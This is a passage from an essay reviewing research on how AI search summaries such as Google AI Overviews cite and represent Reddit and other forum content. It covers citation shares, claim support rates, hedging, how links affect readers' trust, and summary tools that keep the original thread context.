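*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary Google results, AI Overviews, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with and without a web search tool. It used 11,000 real Google searches from the public Natural Questions collection, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. Reddit appeared in the ordinary results for 42% of searches and in AI Overviews for 7%. For Quora, the figures were 24% and 8%. When GPT-4o-mini used its search tool, 0.1% of its citations were to social media and forums, and 27.3% were to encyclopedias and other reference sites.

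Part of the gap between 42% and 7% may come from how the results were counted. Only 57.8% of the queries produced an overview, so if the 7% is a share of all queries, it is about 12% of those with an overview. Overviews also had fewer links than ordinary results, an average of 7.0 against 9.3. When Huang and colleagues counted links instead of queries, the gap was much smaller, with social media and forums making up 8.5% of links in overviews and 13.4% in ordinary results.

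Grossman and colleagues avoided both problems. They compared sources only for the 7,439 queries for which every tool in their study returned sources, and the overviews had slightly more links than the ordinary results. Even so, the share of queries with a Reddit link was 27.9 percentage points lower for overviews. The share with a Quora link was 6.4 points lower and the share with a Stack Exchange link 2.9 points lower, but the share with a link to YouTube, which Google owns, was 17.1 points higher. At most about one in eight of the queries compared came from a collection based on Reddit posts. These may have favoured Reddit in the ordinary results, but there were too few of them to explain the whole gap.

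| Audit | What it measured | AI Overviews | Ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Queries with a Reddit link | 7% | 42% |
| Huang and colleagues | Links to social media and forums | 8.5% | 13.4% |
| Grossman and colleagues | Queries with a Reddit link | 27.9 points lower | Baseline |
| Xu and colleagues | Links to platforms for user-generated content | 14.2% | 49.9% |

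Xu and colleagues counted YouTube, Facebook and Instagram as user-generated content, and these sites, rather than forums, supplied most of the 14.2% in the last row. Reddit supplied 0.87% of all the links in overviews.

Natural Questions is a set of searches for information from around 2018, such as "when was the first cell phone call made", and few of them call for a stranger's experience. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, old model. But Goyal and colleagues got a similar result with 1,000 questions based on Reddit requests for advice and support. When they required the models to search, none of GPT-4o-mini's 2,105 citations led to Reddit, and only seven of GPT-5's 2,065 did. They used OpenAI's programming interface, so people using ChatGPT or a newer model might see more forum links.

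Citing fewer forums may make overviews more reliable. Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1, and the sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of ordinary results. They attribute part of this difference to the overviews' smaller share of user-generated content. But the first three ordinary results, where people are more likely to look, scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources. The scores also apply to whole websites, so an electrician's answer on Reddit gets the same score as a stranger's guess there.

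### Citing a page without using much of it

A link shows that a tool found a page, but not how much of the page the answer used. Huang and colleagues measured that use for 1,100 queries per tool. They split each answer into single statements and each cited page into blocks of about 100 words, then used a language model to estimate the probability that a block implied a statement. The average of these probabilities for page *k* on query *q* is *p(q,k)*, and the average over the *K* pages cited in the answer is *p̄(q)*.

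They then applied the equal-coverage formula (EC) from the research on review summaries, with cited pages in place of groups of reviewers.

Suppose an overview cites an encyclopedia article with a coverage of 0.60, a news story with 0.50 and a Reddit thread with 0.25. The average is 0.45, so the three pages differ from it by 0.15, 0.05 and 0.20, and EC is about 0.13.

EC shows that an answer used its sources unevenly, but not whether the same kinds of source lose out each time. For that, Huang and colleagues used coverage parity:

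$$CP=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\left|\mathbb{E}_q\left[p(q,k)-\bar{p}(q)\mid \text{attr}(k)=a\right]\right|$$

*A* is a set of source types, such as encyclopedias, government sites and forums. The term inside the bars is the average gap for one type across all the answers. In the example, the Reddit thread's gap is −0.20, or 20 points below average. If forum pages were sometimes above average and sometimes below, their gaps would cancel out, so only a consistent pattern would raise CP.

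In AI Overviews, coverage of forums and social media was 22.1 points below the average for the pages cited with them. Government sites were 3.5 points below and Wikipedia was 5.4 points above. Average coverage was about 45%, so a forum page contributed roughly half as much as a typical source. Overviews seem to cite forums less often than ordinary search results do, and to use less of the forum pages they cite than of other sources.

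The second part of that conclusion is shaky. Pages of under 200 words were 17.7 points below average whatever their type, so some of the forum gap may be due to page length. The result for Reddit alone, based on 149 pages, was also −22.1 points, which suggests that Reddit accounts for nearly all of the forum category. Reddit pages are hard to download automatically, which is why Xu and colleagues skipped them. If Huang and colleagues' software captured a post without its comments, the page would look short and barely used, even if the overview relied on a missing comment. A fairer test would confirm that the downloaded text included the comments, then compare forum pages with other pages of the same length.

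### Does search remove hedging?

Huang and colleagues also report that search cuts hedging by up to 60%. They counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps", which made up 2.5% of the words in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search and 1.0% in Google's AI Overviews. The 60% figure comes from comparing the overviews with another company's model answering from memory, not with the pages the overviews cite, so it isn't evidence that overviews remove doubts the original writers expressed.

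Goyal and colleagues did compare answers with their source comments, and they found more hedging in Reddit Answers than in the comments. The table shows the results of both audits.

| Answers | Compared with | Change in hedging |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | GPT-4o-mini without search | −60% |
| GPT-4o-mini with search | The same model without search | −40% |
| Reddit Answers | The comments it quoted | +17% |
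| GPT-4o-mini with search | The comments Reddit Answers quoted | −21% |
| GPT-5 with search | The comments Reddit Answers quoted | No clear change |

Only the Reddit Answers row compares a tool with its own sources. In the last two rows, the GPT models answered the same questions but almost never used Reddit.

The 40% drop is the best evidence about the effect of search itself because the model stayed the same. Even that drop may be reasonable, since a model that has just looked up the date of the first mobile phone call has less reason to write "perhaps" than one answering without search.

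Words such as "always" were about half as common in AI Overviews as in GPT-4o-mini without search, so Huang and colleagues' claim that search preserves the language of confidence is too strong. The ratio of confident to tentative words did rise, from 0.39 to 0.49. Neither audit traced individual hedges from a comment to an answer.

### One claim in nine

Xu and colleagues tested Google's statement that AI Overviews generally don't make things up. They split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with every page its overview cited, except pages on the social platforms they skipped. The examples in the table come from their data.

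| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page states the claim | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| A cited page supports it less directly | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. |
| Cited pages conflict | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film, but one page dates it to 2023 |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, but a page says it only loops around |
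| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | A particular website sells Coachella tickets |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% of claims. Every claim had support in 41.9% of overviews, while fewer than half of the claims did in 2.7%. Two people checked 100 of the language model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The software that split the overviews into claims missed about 17% of the facts in a sample, so the audit doesn't cover everything the overviews stated.

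An unsupported claim may still be true. Fewer than half of the climate claims had support, mainly because many were about the weather. An overview could give the correct temperature, but the cited page might show a different one by the time the researchers downloaded it. The test was lenient in one way, because a claim passed if any cited page supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page.

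The missing social pages matter more for forums. Xu and colleagues did not download pages from Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and several similar sites, which often require a login and block automated visitors. A claim that came only from a Reddit comment would have counted as unsupported, even if the overview reported the comment accurately. Of the claims that were contradicted or missing, 59.9% came from overviews that cited at least one user-generated source. If those sources supported all of these claims, the overall rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. That is the most generous assumption, so the true rate on this test probably lies between the two.

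In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited four early AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements, as Huang and colleagues recount. The two audits covered different products and used different tests, so the difference between 51.5% and 89.0% doesn't measure progress.

### Claims from forum comments

None of these audits of web-wide tools gives a separate support rate for claims that come from forums. The closest substitute is Goyal and colleagues' check of Reddit Answers, which uses only Reddit threads as sources. They checked 2,000 claims from its answers for support in the comments the answer quoted, the comments it listed without quoting, and the eight most similar comments elsewhere in the retrieved threads.

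Two automatic checkers gave very different results. MiniCheck, a model built to test whether a text supports a claim, found no support for 28.8% of the claims. GPT-4o-mini found none for 11.0%. Both found no support for 8.7%, and at least one found none for 31.1%.

The second checker's 11.0% matches Xu and colleagues' figure only by coincidence, since the tools, questions and checking methods all differed. Goyal and colleagues do not treat any of their figures as the true rate. MiniCheck is about 77% accurate on a standard test, and paraphrases that combine several comments are especially hard to check. Xu and colleagues had people review a sample of verdicts, but Goyal and colleagues relied on agreement between two programs, which can make the same mistake. Still, both checkers found the most unsupported claims in answers about finance.

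Searching beyond the quoted comments also made the test easier for Reddit Answers to pass. Someone who clicks on the quotations sees only the first of the three sets of comments, so they would find support for fewer claims than the researchers did.

An audit of AI Overviews could settle the question by getting Reddit threads through the site's official API, as Goyal and colleagues did, and reporting results separately for claims that cite a thread. It would need far more forum citations than the trending searches produced, since Reddit supplied less than 1% of the links.

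### When a supported claim still misleads

Even a perfect support rate would not show that an answer represents a forum fairly. The invented heater summary makes about five claims: users mostly favour the extension cord, several say it works fine, one has done it for years, another recommends the wall socket, and one mentions a garage fire. The last four match comments in the thread, and the first would also pass if the checker took the joke about the fire brigade as a yes. The summary would score 80% or 100%, although most of the votes in the thread went to warnings against the extension cord.

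The check covers only what the answer includes, so it can't show that the summary left out the electrician's trade, the cause of the fire or the scores, or that the tool never selected a dissenting comment. In Goyal and colleagues' audit, comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those that Reddit Answers used. Some of the low-scoring comments deserved their scores, but an answer can omit a good objection and still have support for every sentence.

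When a tool turns someone's testimony into general advice, the advice can also pass the check. If someone wrote that disputing a charge worked for them, a checker may well accept "disputing the charge can work" as supported, although the claim rests on a single success.

Jokes cause the same trouble. The suggestion to put glue on pizza closely matched its source. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua that was due to take place later that night. The overview named Paul as the winner. Of the several pages it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account said that he had won. Xu and colleagues' method would have skipped Facebook and marked the claim as unsupported, while a method that included Facebook could have marked it as supported. Neither result would have shown that the overview had treated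 satire as news.

To catch such errors, auditors would have to check more than whether a source contains each claim. They could record whether the writer was serious, whether the answer makes clear how many people the claim comes from, and whether a reply disputed it. These judgments are harder to automate, so an audit that included them would probably have to cover fewer answers.

### Leading questions and false balance

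An answer can also mislead through its framing. Grossman and colleagues included 1,000 questions on debate topics, such as whether governments should restrict meat to slow global warming. On these topics, 33.4% of the overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of answers from Google's Gemini model. Some of those overviews may have given both sides further down, but a reader who stopped at the first sentence would have seen only one.

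Presenting two sides can be just as misleading when one of them is false. Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam studied this problem using two conspiracy theories in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026). The first is that the trails behind aircraft are "chemtrails", part of a programme to change the weather or climate. The second is that "15-minute cities", a plan for efficient neighbourhoods, are a scheme by global elites to monitor and control residents.

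The researchers used online forums and Google Trends to write queries, some neutral and some in the language of believers, and collected the first page of Google results for a week in January 2026. Overviews generally rejected the theories, but often did little more than call them misinformation. Of the overviews on 15-minute cities, 12.5% presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The wording of a query also affected the overview. For example, a search for "15 minute city segregation" could produce a notably different overview from a search for "15-minute cities".

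The researchers deliberately chose a subject that attracts false claims, so the 12.5% is not a general error rate. Overviews about chemtrails, a much older theory, rarely mentioned the conspiracy. For the believers' queries, ordinary search also returned YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories.

Google replied that overviews, like traditional search, "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". It said that the vast majority are accurate, and that it uses cases where they misinterpret a page or "miss some context" to improve its systems. This matching may help explain the finding about wording, because a search that uses believers' terms is likely to match pages by other believers. On an ordinary results page, people can at least see that such a claim comes from a Facebook post. An overview can attribute it to "critics", which is accurate but doesn't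 tell readers who the critics are.

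## How do readers judge a summary without the original cues?

Readers of an AI summary usually can't see who wrote the original comments, how people voted or what anyone replied. They still have some credibility cues, such as smooth prose, a familiar company name and links to sources. Researchers have studied links the most. A link can restore the missing context for people who click it, but few people do, and links can raise trust even when nobody checks them.

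### How often people follow the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (July 2025) used the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults. In April, the researchers repeated each of the group's 68,879 Google searches to see which ones produced an AI Overview, and about 18% did.

| What people did next | Results page with an overview | Results page without one |
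|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a link in the overview | 1% of visits | Not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

These figures don't prove that AI overviews discourage clicking. Google shows overviews more often for questions, and someone who wants a single fact may not need to open a page anyway. The 1% may also be slightly low, because Pew recorded at most three links from each overview.

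Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided the first problem with a randomised experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. For two weeks, 1,065 Americans had a browser extension installed. For some of them, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of the people in this group and in the group with normal Google search noticed no change or weren't sure.

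When a search triggered an overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites on average, and people whose overview was hidden made 0.61. Overviews therefore cut clicks by about 38%. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that triggered no overview. Overviews reduced clicks only when they were at the top of the page.

People clicked no outside link in 72% of searches with an overview and 54% of searches without one. This suggests that in roughly 18 of every 100 searches with an overview, it replaced a visit to at least one page. In another 54, people wouldn't have opened a page anyway, so they would have missed a forum's social context even without AI.

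Google has said that AI search features are broadly good for websites and that overviews bring them higher-quality visits. In a later article on the experiment, Agarwal and Sen reported that people who clicked stayed on the site about as long, and left immediately about as often, whether or not they saw an overview. Links inside the overviews accounted for only about 8% of all clicks.

Chatbots also rarely send people to other sites. According to *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions between October 2024 and July 2025 led to a visit to another site. In July 2025, 1.3% of individual messages did. A session can contain many messages, and Pew counted visits to results pages, so we can't use these percentages to tell whether ChatGPT or Google sends people to other sites more often.

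People may also check an answer without using its links. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American chatbot users to describe their habits. Only 14 said they always verified answers, and 39 said they never did. Reading what other people had said online was among the three most common ways of checking, so some people look for the kind of discussion that a summary replaces.

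### Do links raise trust when they support nothing?

The largest experiment on links is *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025). In it, 4,927 Americans each read nine answers from Google's AI search in spring 2024, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Li and Aral changed only what appeared around or on top of the text. They measured trust as the average of participants' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

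| What participants saw | Compared with | Difference in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | The same answer without links | +0.09 |
| One bad link among the sources | Only valid links | No clear change |
| Highlighting that showed certainty or uncertainty | The same answer without highlighting | −0.16 |
| A note that few users found the answer helpful | A note that many did | −0.21 |

Adding links raised trust, and replacing one of them with a broken or irrelevant link did not lower it noticeably. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer, so they seem to have given the links some attention. Even when the first answer they saw contained a bad link, which is when they spent the most time, they didn't trust it noticeably less.

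Li and Aral conclude that links create trust even when they are broken or made up. Their test was milder than their conclusion suggests, because each altered answer had only one bad link and kept its other sources. The answer's text also stayed the same, so a claim could still be true even if its link was bad. Links had a small overall effect, less than a tenth of a point, though it was larger among people without a college degree and people who had not worked in technology.

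*Search Arena* (2025) reports a similar pattern in users' preferences between AI answers. Preference had almost the same association with citations that supported a claim (coefficient 0.29) as with irrelevant citations (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association. The study didn't randomise citations, so answers with many of them may have appealed to users for other reasons.

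Together, the two studies suggest that links can increase trust somewhat even when they don't support the claim. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees explained that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". In the invented heater thread, a link beside "users mostly favour running a space heater from an extension cord" might reassure readers in the same way, although anyone who opened it would find the electrician's warning.

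Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant in a web browser. Citations made answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel they needed to check them. Those who did check facts often went to the same sources as Copilot. This can catch Copilot's misreadings of a source, but not errors in the source itself.

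Links don't have this effect for every kind of question. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) compared several ways of explaining AI answers and found that naming sources raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions. Participants largely ignored the sources on subjective questions. People often use forums for subjective questions, such as which kettle is nicest to use, so links may do little to help or mislead them there.

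Citations can also help people reject false claims. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers questions about data. Its citations opened a small window showing the steps and results behind a claim, so readers didn't have to leave the page and search a long thread for the evidence. Compared with no explanation, these citations tended to lead participants to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. For incorrect claims, the citations also worked better than showing the program code, presumably because the steps were easier to follow.

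### Signs of certainty

When someone on a forum writes "it worked for me, but my heater is tiny", readers learn that the writer has doubts and why. AI tools can replace such hedging with a colour, a label or a percentage.

Li and Aral tested highlighting statements in two colours. Green marked statements for which Google had supposedly found similar content online, and orange marked those for which it had found different content or none. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange highlighting than for answers with both colours, so the orange-only answers probably account for most of the average drop in the table. Some of that drop may have been sensible, since the researchers chose statements with conflicting evidence online for the orange highlighting. They measured how much people trusted the answers, not whether people became better at spotting mistakes.

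Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 Americans one chatbot exchange about gardening, mathematics or medicine, and varied whether the answer was right. Some exchanges had a high or low confidence label, some had a figure of 85% or 30%, and others had source icons, with or without a sentence about how well the sources agreed. A comparison group saw none of these.

The confidence and source indicators slightly affected people's first impressions, but these effects vanished once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Outside an experiment, people usually aren't told the correct answer, so a misleading first impression could last. Participants were sceptical of the medical answers regardless of the indicator.

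The same researchers interviewed eight AI users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. If an answer about heaters came with "85% confidence", readers wouldn't know whether the doubt was about the cord, the heater or the people who had posted.

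### The company, the prose and the position

Li and Aral tested whether people distrust AI answers as such by taking the text they had labelled as AI and presenting it to one group as an ordinary Google search result, telling them that AI had not created it. Trust was only 0.04 points higher than for the version labelled as AI, and that difference didn't hold up in a stricter statistical check. People were also somewhat more willing to share the ordinary result with a friend, and that difference did hold up. Both versions came from Google, so the experiment can't measure how much the company's name adds.

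AI answers can also have their own ratings. In Li and Aral's experiment, notes showed the percentage of users who had supposedly found an answer helpful. The researchers had picked these figures at random, from 5% to 35% or from 65% to 95%, and people trusted answers with high figures more. This resembles herding on forums, except that the rating covers a whole answer, so readers can't tell which of its claims people liked.

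People tend to find statements more believable when they are easy to read, and an AI summary usually reads more smoothly than a thread full of half-finished arguments. This effect is harder to study, and Li and Aral's experiment couldn't measure it because all the participants read the same words.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding a whole summary. The researchers showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. Attitudes moved towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. Summaries that stressed harms also reduced people's support for related policies and their intention to act, while summaries that stressed benefits had no clear effect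 on either.

A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes slightly more than one in the middle. But the comparison group saw no extra text, so a one-sided paragraph written by a person might have changed them just as much. An answer may also persuade readers without their rating it as more credible. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), an experiment with four ways of displaying sources, the display had little effect on perceived credibility, but listing the sources in a sidebar made people agree more with claims about the topic.

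### Who asks for more

A reader who notices that a summary is thin can ask another question. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *When Content is Goliath and Algorithm is David*, found that some people are more likely to do this than others. They first compared the sources of AI Overviews with ordinary Google results. The overviews tended to cite pages whose wording is predictable to a language model, and the cited pages were more alike in content than the ordinary results.

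Ma and colleagues then built an imitation of AI Overviews and recruited people online to use it for a writing task. Half received summaries of ordinary web pages, and the other half received summaries of similar pages that a language model had polished. The summaries of polished pages drew on more websites and contained more varied information, although the researchers had expected that polishing might make everything sound the same.

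The benefit of a fuller summary depended on education. People without postgraduate education asked few follow-up questions in either group, and they wrote longer, more informative texts when the summary was fuller. People with postgraduate education asked extra questions when a summary seemed thin, so a fuller one saved them time but didn't change how informative their writing was.

Readers who accept the first answer probably won't find out what a summary leaves out. If it omits the garage fire, they are unlikely to ask whether anyone had an accident. But Ma and colleagues measured the variety of information, not its accuracy. Everyone in their experiment also had an AI summary, so the experiment can't show whether people would have learned more from the original pages. Polishing a forum comment could also remove the slang or hesitation that helps readers judge its writer.

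### How summaries change the discussion

*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on simulated social media sites. AI summaries raised the quality of participants' comments without systematically increasing toxicity or negative emotion. They also reduced engagement with the threads and made comments closer in meaning to the summary.

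The first result is good evidence for summaries. Newcomers to a long thread often repeat a point or miss the main objection, and a summary could help them avoid both mistakes. The second result matters because a forum depends on people who read far enough to vote, correct errors and answer questions. If fewer people read that far, later readers will have less social context, even if they open the thread itself.

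Similar comments could be a good thing, since several people who read the same accurate safety advice ought to agree about it. But comments based on the same summary are not independent, and an error in the summary could spread to all of them. If an AI tool later summarized the thread, it might count those comments as separate support for the error.

Borrowing may also explain part of both the gain in quality and the rise in similarity, since a comment that borrows a well-made argument will look better and more like its source. Researchers could separate the two by rating only the comments' points that were not in the summary. If those points were also better, the summary would have helped people think of their own arguments.

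*Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of summary in an experiment with 144 people and simulated discussions. Showing people what percentage of commenters agreed made them conform more, while written summaries could suggest a false balance between the sides. A percentage therefore restores some of the information in votes, but also the pressure to follow the crowd. It could do harm if the tool miscounted, for example by taking the fire-brigade joke as a yes.

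### "They want Reddit"

Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, told shareholders in July 2026: "People don't want a summary of Reddit; they want Reddit." Engadget's *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews* reports that he also said overviews had not helped Reddit as much as traditional search links. iTiger's *Reddit CEO Declares ‘People Don’t Want AI Summaries—They Want Reddit’* quotes another remark from the same period, in which he contrasted AI summaries with Reddit's "deep discussions, passionate debates, and lived experiences".

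Reddit has a lot of money at stake. Its traffic from search had recently fallen, and it was reconsidering its relationship with Google, including their $60 million licensing deal. Agarwal and Sen note that shareholders have sued Reddit over the effect of AI Overviews on its traffic. Reddit also makes its own AI summaries with Reddit Answers, and Huffman wants people to use the site as a search engine, according to Engadget's *Reddit should be a 'go-to search engine,' Steve Huffman says*. The company therefore gains if people read summaries on Reddit instead of on Google.

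Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives Huffman's claim only partial support, though the claim could still be true. People who lost the overviews were just as satisfied with Google as everyone else and found information just as easily. People who kept them opened fewer websites and were equally satisfied. Neither group seems to have missed what it went without, whether summaries or website visits. However, the survey asked about Google searches in general, and people looking for other people's experiences might have answered differently.

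## Can a summary keep the context?

A summary can keep some of a forum's context if it quotes people instead of paraphrasing them, identifies them, or stays attached to the thread so readers can open it. Google has begun to quote and identify people in its summaries, and researchers have built tools that keep summaries attached to the thread. So far, tests on readers show little about whether these methods help people decide what to believe.

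### A name and a quotation

In May 2026, Google announced that its AI answers would include previews of writing from forums, social media and other first-hand sources. Budaraju (2026) wrote in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that Google would add details to the links for these sources, "like a creator's name, handle, or community name". Someone who asks how to photograph the northern lights might see quotations about exposure time from a photography forum, with a link naming the community.

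Quotations keep the writer's own hedges and first-person wording, so "Done it for years" would still read as one person's experience. But a quotation can mislead if the tool leaves out the reply about the garage. The details Budaraju lists don't include flair, votes or replies.

Newcomers learn very little from a username, though regulars may know that the person behind it gives sound advice about wiring or never posts seriously. "Fucksmith", who posted the pizza glue comment, is an exception. A community's name is usually more informative, but nobody could learn from a home-repair forum's name that its regulars joke about risky plans. Google's stated aim was to help people choose which discussions to read or join, and a community name may be enough for that.

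The title above the quotations is a bigger problem. Engadget's *Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice* reports that the title in Google's sample screenshot was "Expert Advice" and that the quotations came from forums, WordPress blogs and Reddit. Google later told Engadget that the title varies. MacRumors' *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* reports that it can also be "Community Perspectives", depending on the query and the response. Neither outlet mentions any check on the quoted people's expertise.

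Some of those people may well be experts, but the heading "Expert Advice" labels everyone in the section an expert. If an unverified "Dr." can make a medical post more credible, a heading from Google might do the same for a whole set of quotations. "Community Perspectives" would be accurate more often because it doesn't imply that the people quoted are experts.

Google had earlier used a plainer title, "What People Suggest", for an experimental feature that summarized health tips from forums and social media. The Guardian reported in March 2026 that Google had dropped the feature, according to KFF Health News' *Google Quietly Nixes AI Search Feature That Gave Health Tips From Strangers*. Android Authority's *Google is finally killing its search tool* reports that the company said it was simplifying Search and that safety was not the reason.

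Google has published some data on labels, but not on these. Budaraju writes that people were significantly more likely to click links labelled as coming from their news subscriptions. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* says people are twice as likely to click through to a site they have marked as preferred. Both labels mark sites that readers already trusted, so the results don't show how people respond to a stranger's handle.

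Forum sources can also appear without the new section. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), a safety review by an American organization that rates media for families, tested Google's AI search from 19 May to 1 July 2026 using accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. Of more than 2,100 citations, 29% led to user-generated material such as Reddit threads and YouTube clips. They were formatted like citations of universities and government agencies, and some answers cited only user-generated material. The count may not include the new previews, and adult accounts might give different results.

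### AI descriptions of the sources

In October 2026, AI-written descriptions appeared on some of the cards that show the sources for a Google AI Overview. Brodie Clark, who spotted them, noted that the wording didn't appear in that form on the cited page and seemed to summarize whatever Google considered relevant to the query. Schwartz saw the descriptions on some test queries but not others, and couldn't tell whether Google was testing or releasing the feature (*Google AI Overview Citation Cards With AI Summary Descriptions*, 2026).

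A description that fits the query could help people choose a link, but it is a poor way to check an overview because the reader is comparing one AI summary with another. If both misread the fire-brigade joke, the card would seem to confirm the mistake. A card that quoted the joke word for word would give the reader a chance to notice the error.

The two changes therefore work against each other. The May previews show people's own words in the answer, but the October descriptions put AI-written text on the cards that link to the sources.

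### Summaries that open into the thread

Summaries that readers can open to see the original comments are older than today's language models. *Wikum* (Zhang, Verou and Karger, 2017) describes a tool that lets people summarize a discussion one branch at a time. An editor picks a comment and its replies and writes a summary of up to 250 words, or half the length of the original text if that is shorter. The summary then hides those comments until a reader clicks on it. Other editors summarize groups of summaries until a single summary covers the whole thread.

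In the heater thread, someone summarizing "Done it for years" would also see the reply about the garage. This keeps the claim and its correction together, as happens when a model retrieves whole branches.

Working in layers adds surprisingly little work. Suppose each summary is a fifth as long as the text it replaces. An editor who reads *w* words then shortens the thread by 4*w*/5. A thread of *W* words can't shrink by more than *W*, so

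$$\text{words read}\le\frac{5W}{4},\qquad \text{words written}\le\frac{W}{4}.$$

For a thread of 7,500 words, the editors would read at most 9,375 words and write 1,875.

A language model could do this with little human effort, but each layer of summary depends on the one below, so if the model misses a joke in the bottom layer, the mistake could distort every layer above. One Wikum editor worried about "crummy summary on top of crummy summary". *TreeReader* (2025), which uses a language model to summarize academic papers in layers, attaches a source reference to each key point so readers can find such errors.

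Zhang and colleagues tested Wikum with 13 readers and three discussions. Each reader had ten minutes to get an overview of a discussion, then tried to pick out the points people had made in it from a list of 12, six of which were genuine. The readers also rated their experience from 0 to 6.

| What they read | Genuine points they picked | Share of picks that were genuine | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
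| Wikum | 67% | 90% | 4.2 |
| A shared document with summaries | 63% | 88% | 3.6 |
| The thread without summaries | 58% | 81% | 2.5 |

Readers liked both kinds of summary significantly more than the plain thread. They also scored higher on remembering points, but with so few readers the differences were not statistically significant. MIT News reported that Wikum users recalled points more accurately, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The test also covered only whether someone had made a point, not which comment it answered.

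The readers used the links between summaries and comments. Some opened a summary because they didn't trust it, and others because a good one had made them curious. Five of the 13 expanded everything and read straight down. The readers were paid volunteers with ten minutes to spend on one discussion, so people who want a quick answer from a search engine may open far less.

Later tools restore other kinds of context. In *A System for Interleaving Discussion and Summarization in Online Collaboration*, Tian, Zhang and Karger (2020) extended Wikum so that a summary changes colour when someone adds a comment beneath it and stays that way until an editor updates it. On a forum, this could alert readers to a warning posted years after a popular answer. In one test, a group using the new tool wrote a more comprehensive and less biased proposal than a group using Google Docs. Only one group used each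 tool, so the difference may have come from the people. Both groups were also writing a document together, so the result is weak evidence about outsiders who only read a summary.

*SUMMIT* (2023), a tool for discussions of software problems, lists who wrote the comments behind each summary. Clicking the summary highlights those comments in the thread. *Indicative Summarization of Long Discussions* (2023) uses language models to produce something closer to a table of contents. A heading such as "Fire risks of extension cords" shows readers where to look without describing what most users think. People who tried these summaries found them useful for exploring long discussions.

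A summary that keeps the reply tree often leaves the same argument scattered across distant branches. A list of points for and against an idea would bring those comments together, but would have to pull them out of their exchanges. Zhang and colleagues found that readers wanted both kinds of summary. They suggest supporting several summaries of the same comments, but warn that this would make the result harder to navigate.

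### Beside the comments, not instead of them

The people interviewed for *Disentangling Threads* also wanted to keep the original comments in view. All 21 had experience of analysing interviews and similar material. In hour-long sessions, they explored a Reddit thread of about 320 comments on how to improve American schools. They then saw a mock-up of an analysis tool that sorted the comments by topic, by role in the discussion (such as a proposal or a disagreement) and by type of reasoning. The researchers had labelled the comments by hand and asked participants to imagine that AI had done it.

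Participants liked the labels because they could quickly compare them with the comments. They were warier of AI summaries, which might leave out a detail they needed. Some suggested putting a summary above the original text or in a separate bubble, as long as it didn't replace the text. Others preferred a tool that only highlighted the relevant parts of each comment. The researchers concluded that summaries took more effort to verify and led people to read the full comments anyway.

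Participants also wanted to know more about who was speaking. Several asked for a way to filter comments by the writer's background, such as teacher, parent or policymaker. One participant thought age and gender would be useful but hoped Reddit didn't collect them, because that would feel like "an invasion of privacy".

The interviewees were a small group, mostly from one university, and they gave opinions about a tool that nobody could use. People who analyse forums for research may also want more detail than someone with a question about heaters. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what careful readers find missing than of what would help most people.

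### The heater summary, rewritten

The original summary of the heater thread has 38 words. This version keeps the flair, the joke, the correction and the votes:

> The comments with the most points warn against running a space heater from an extension cord. A user labelled "Electrician" says to plug it straight into the wall (412 points). One user has run theirs from an extension cord for years (35), but another replied that their garage burned that way (290). The top comment jokes about keeping the fire brigade on speed dial (510). Two others say an extension cord works fine (3 and 2).

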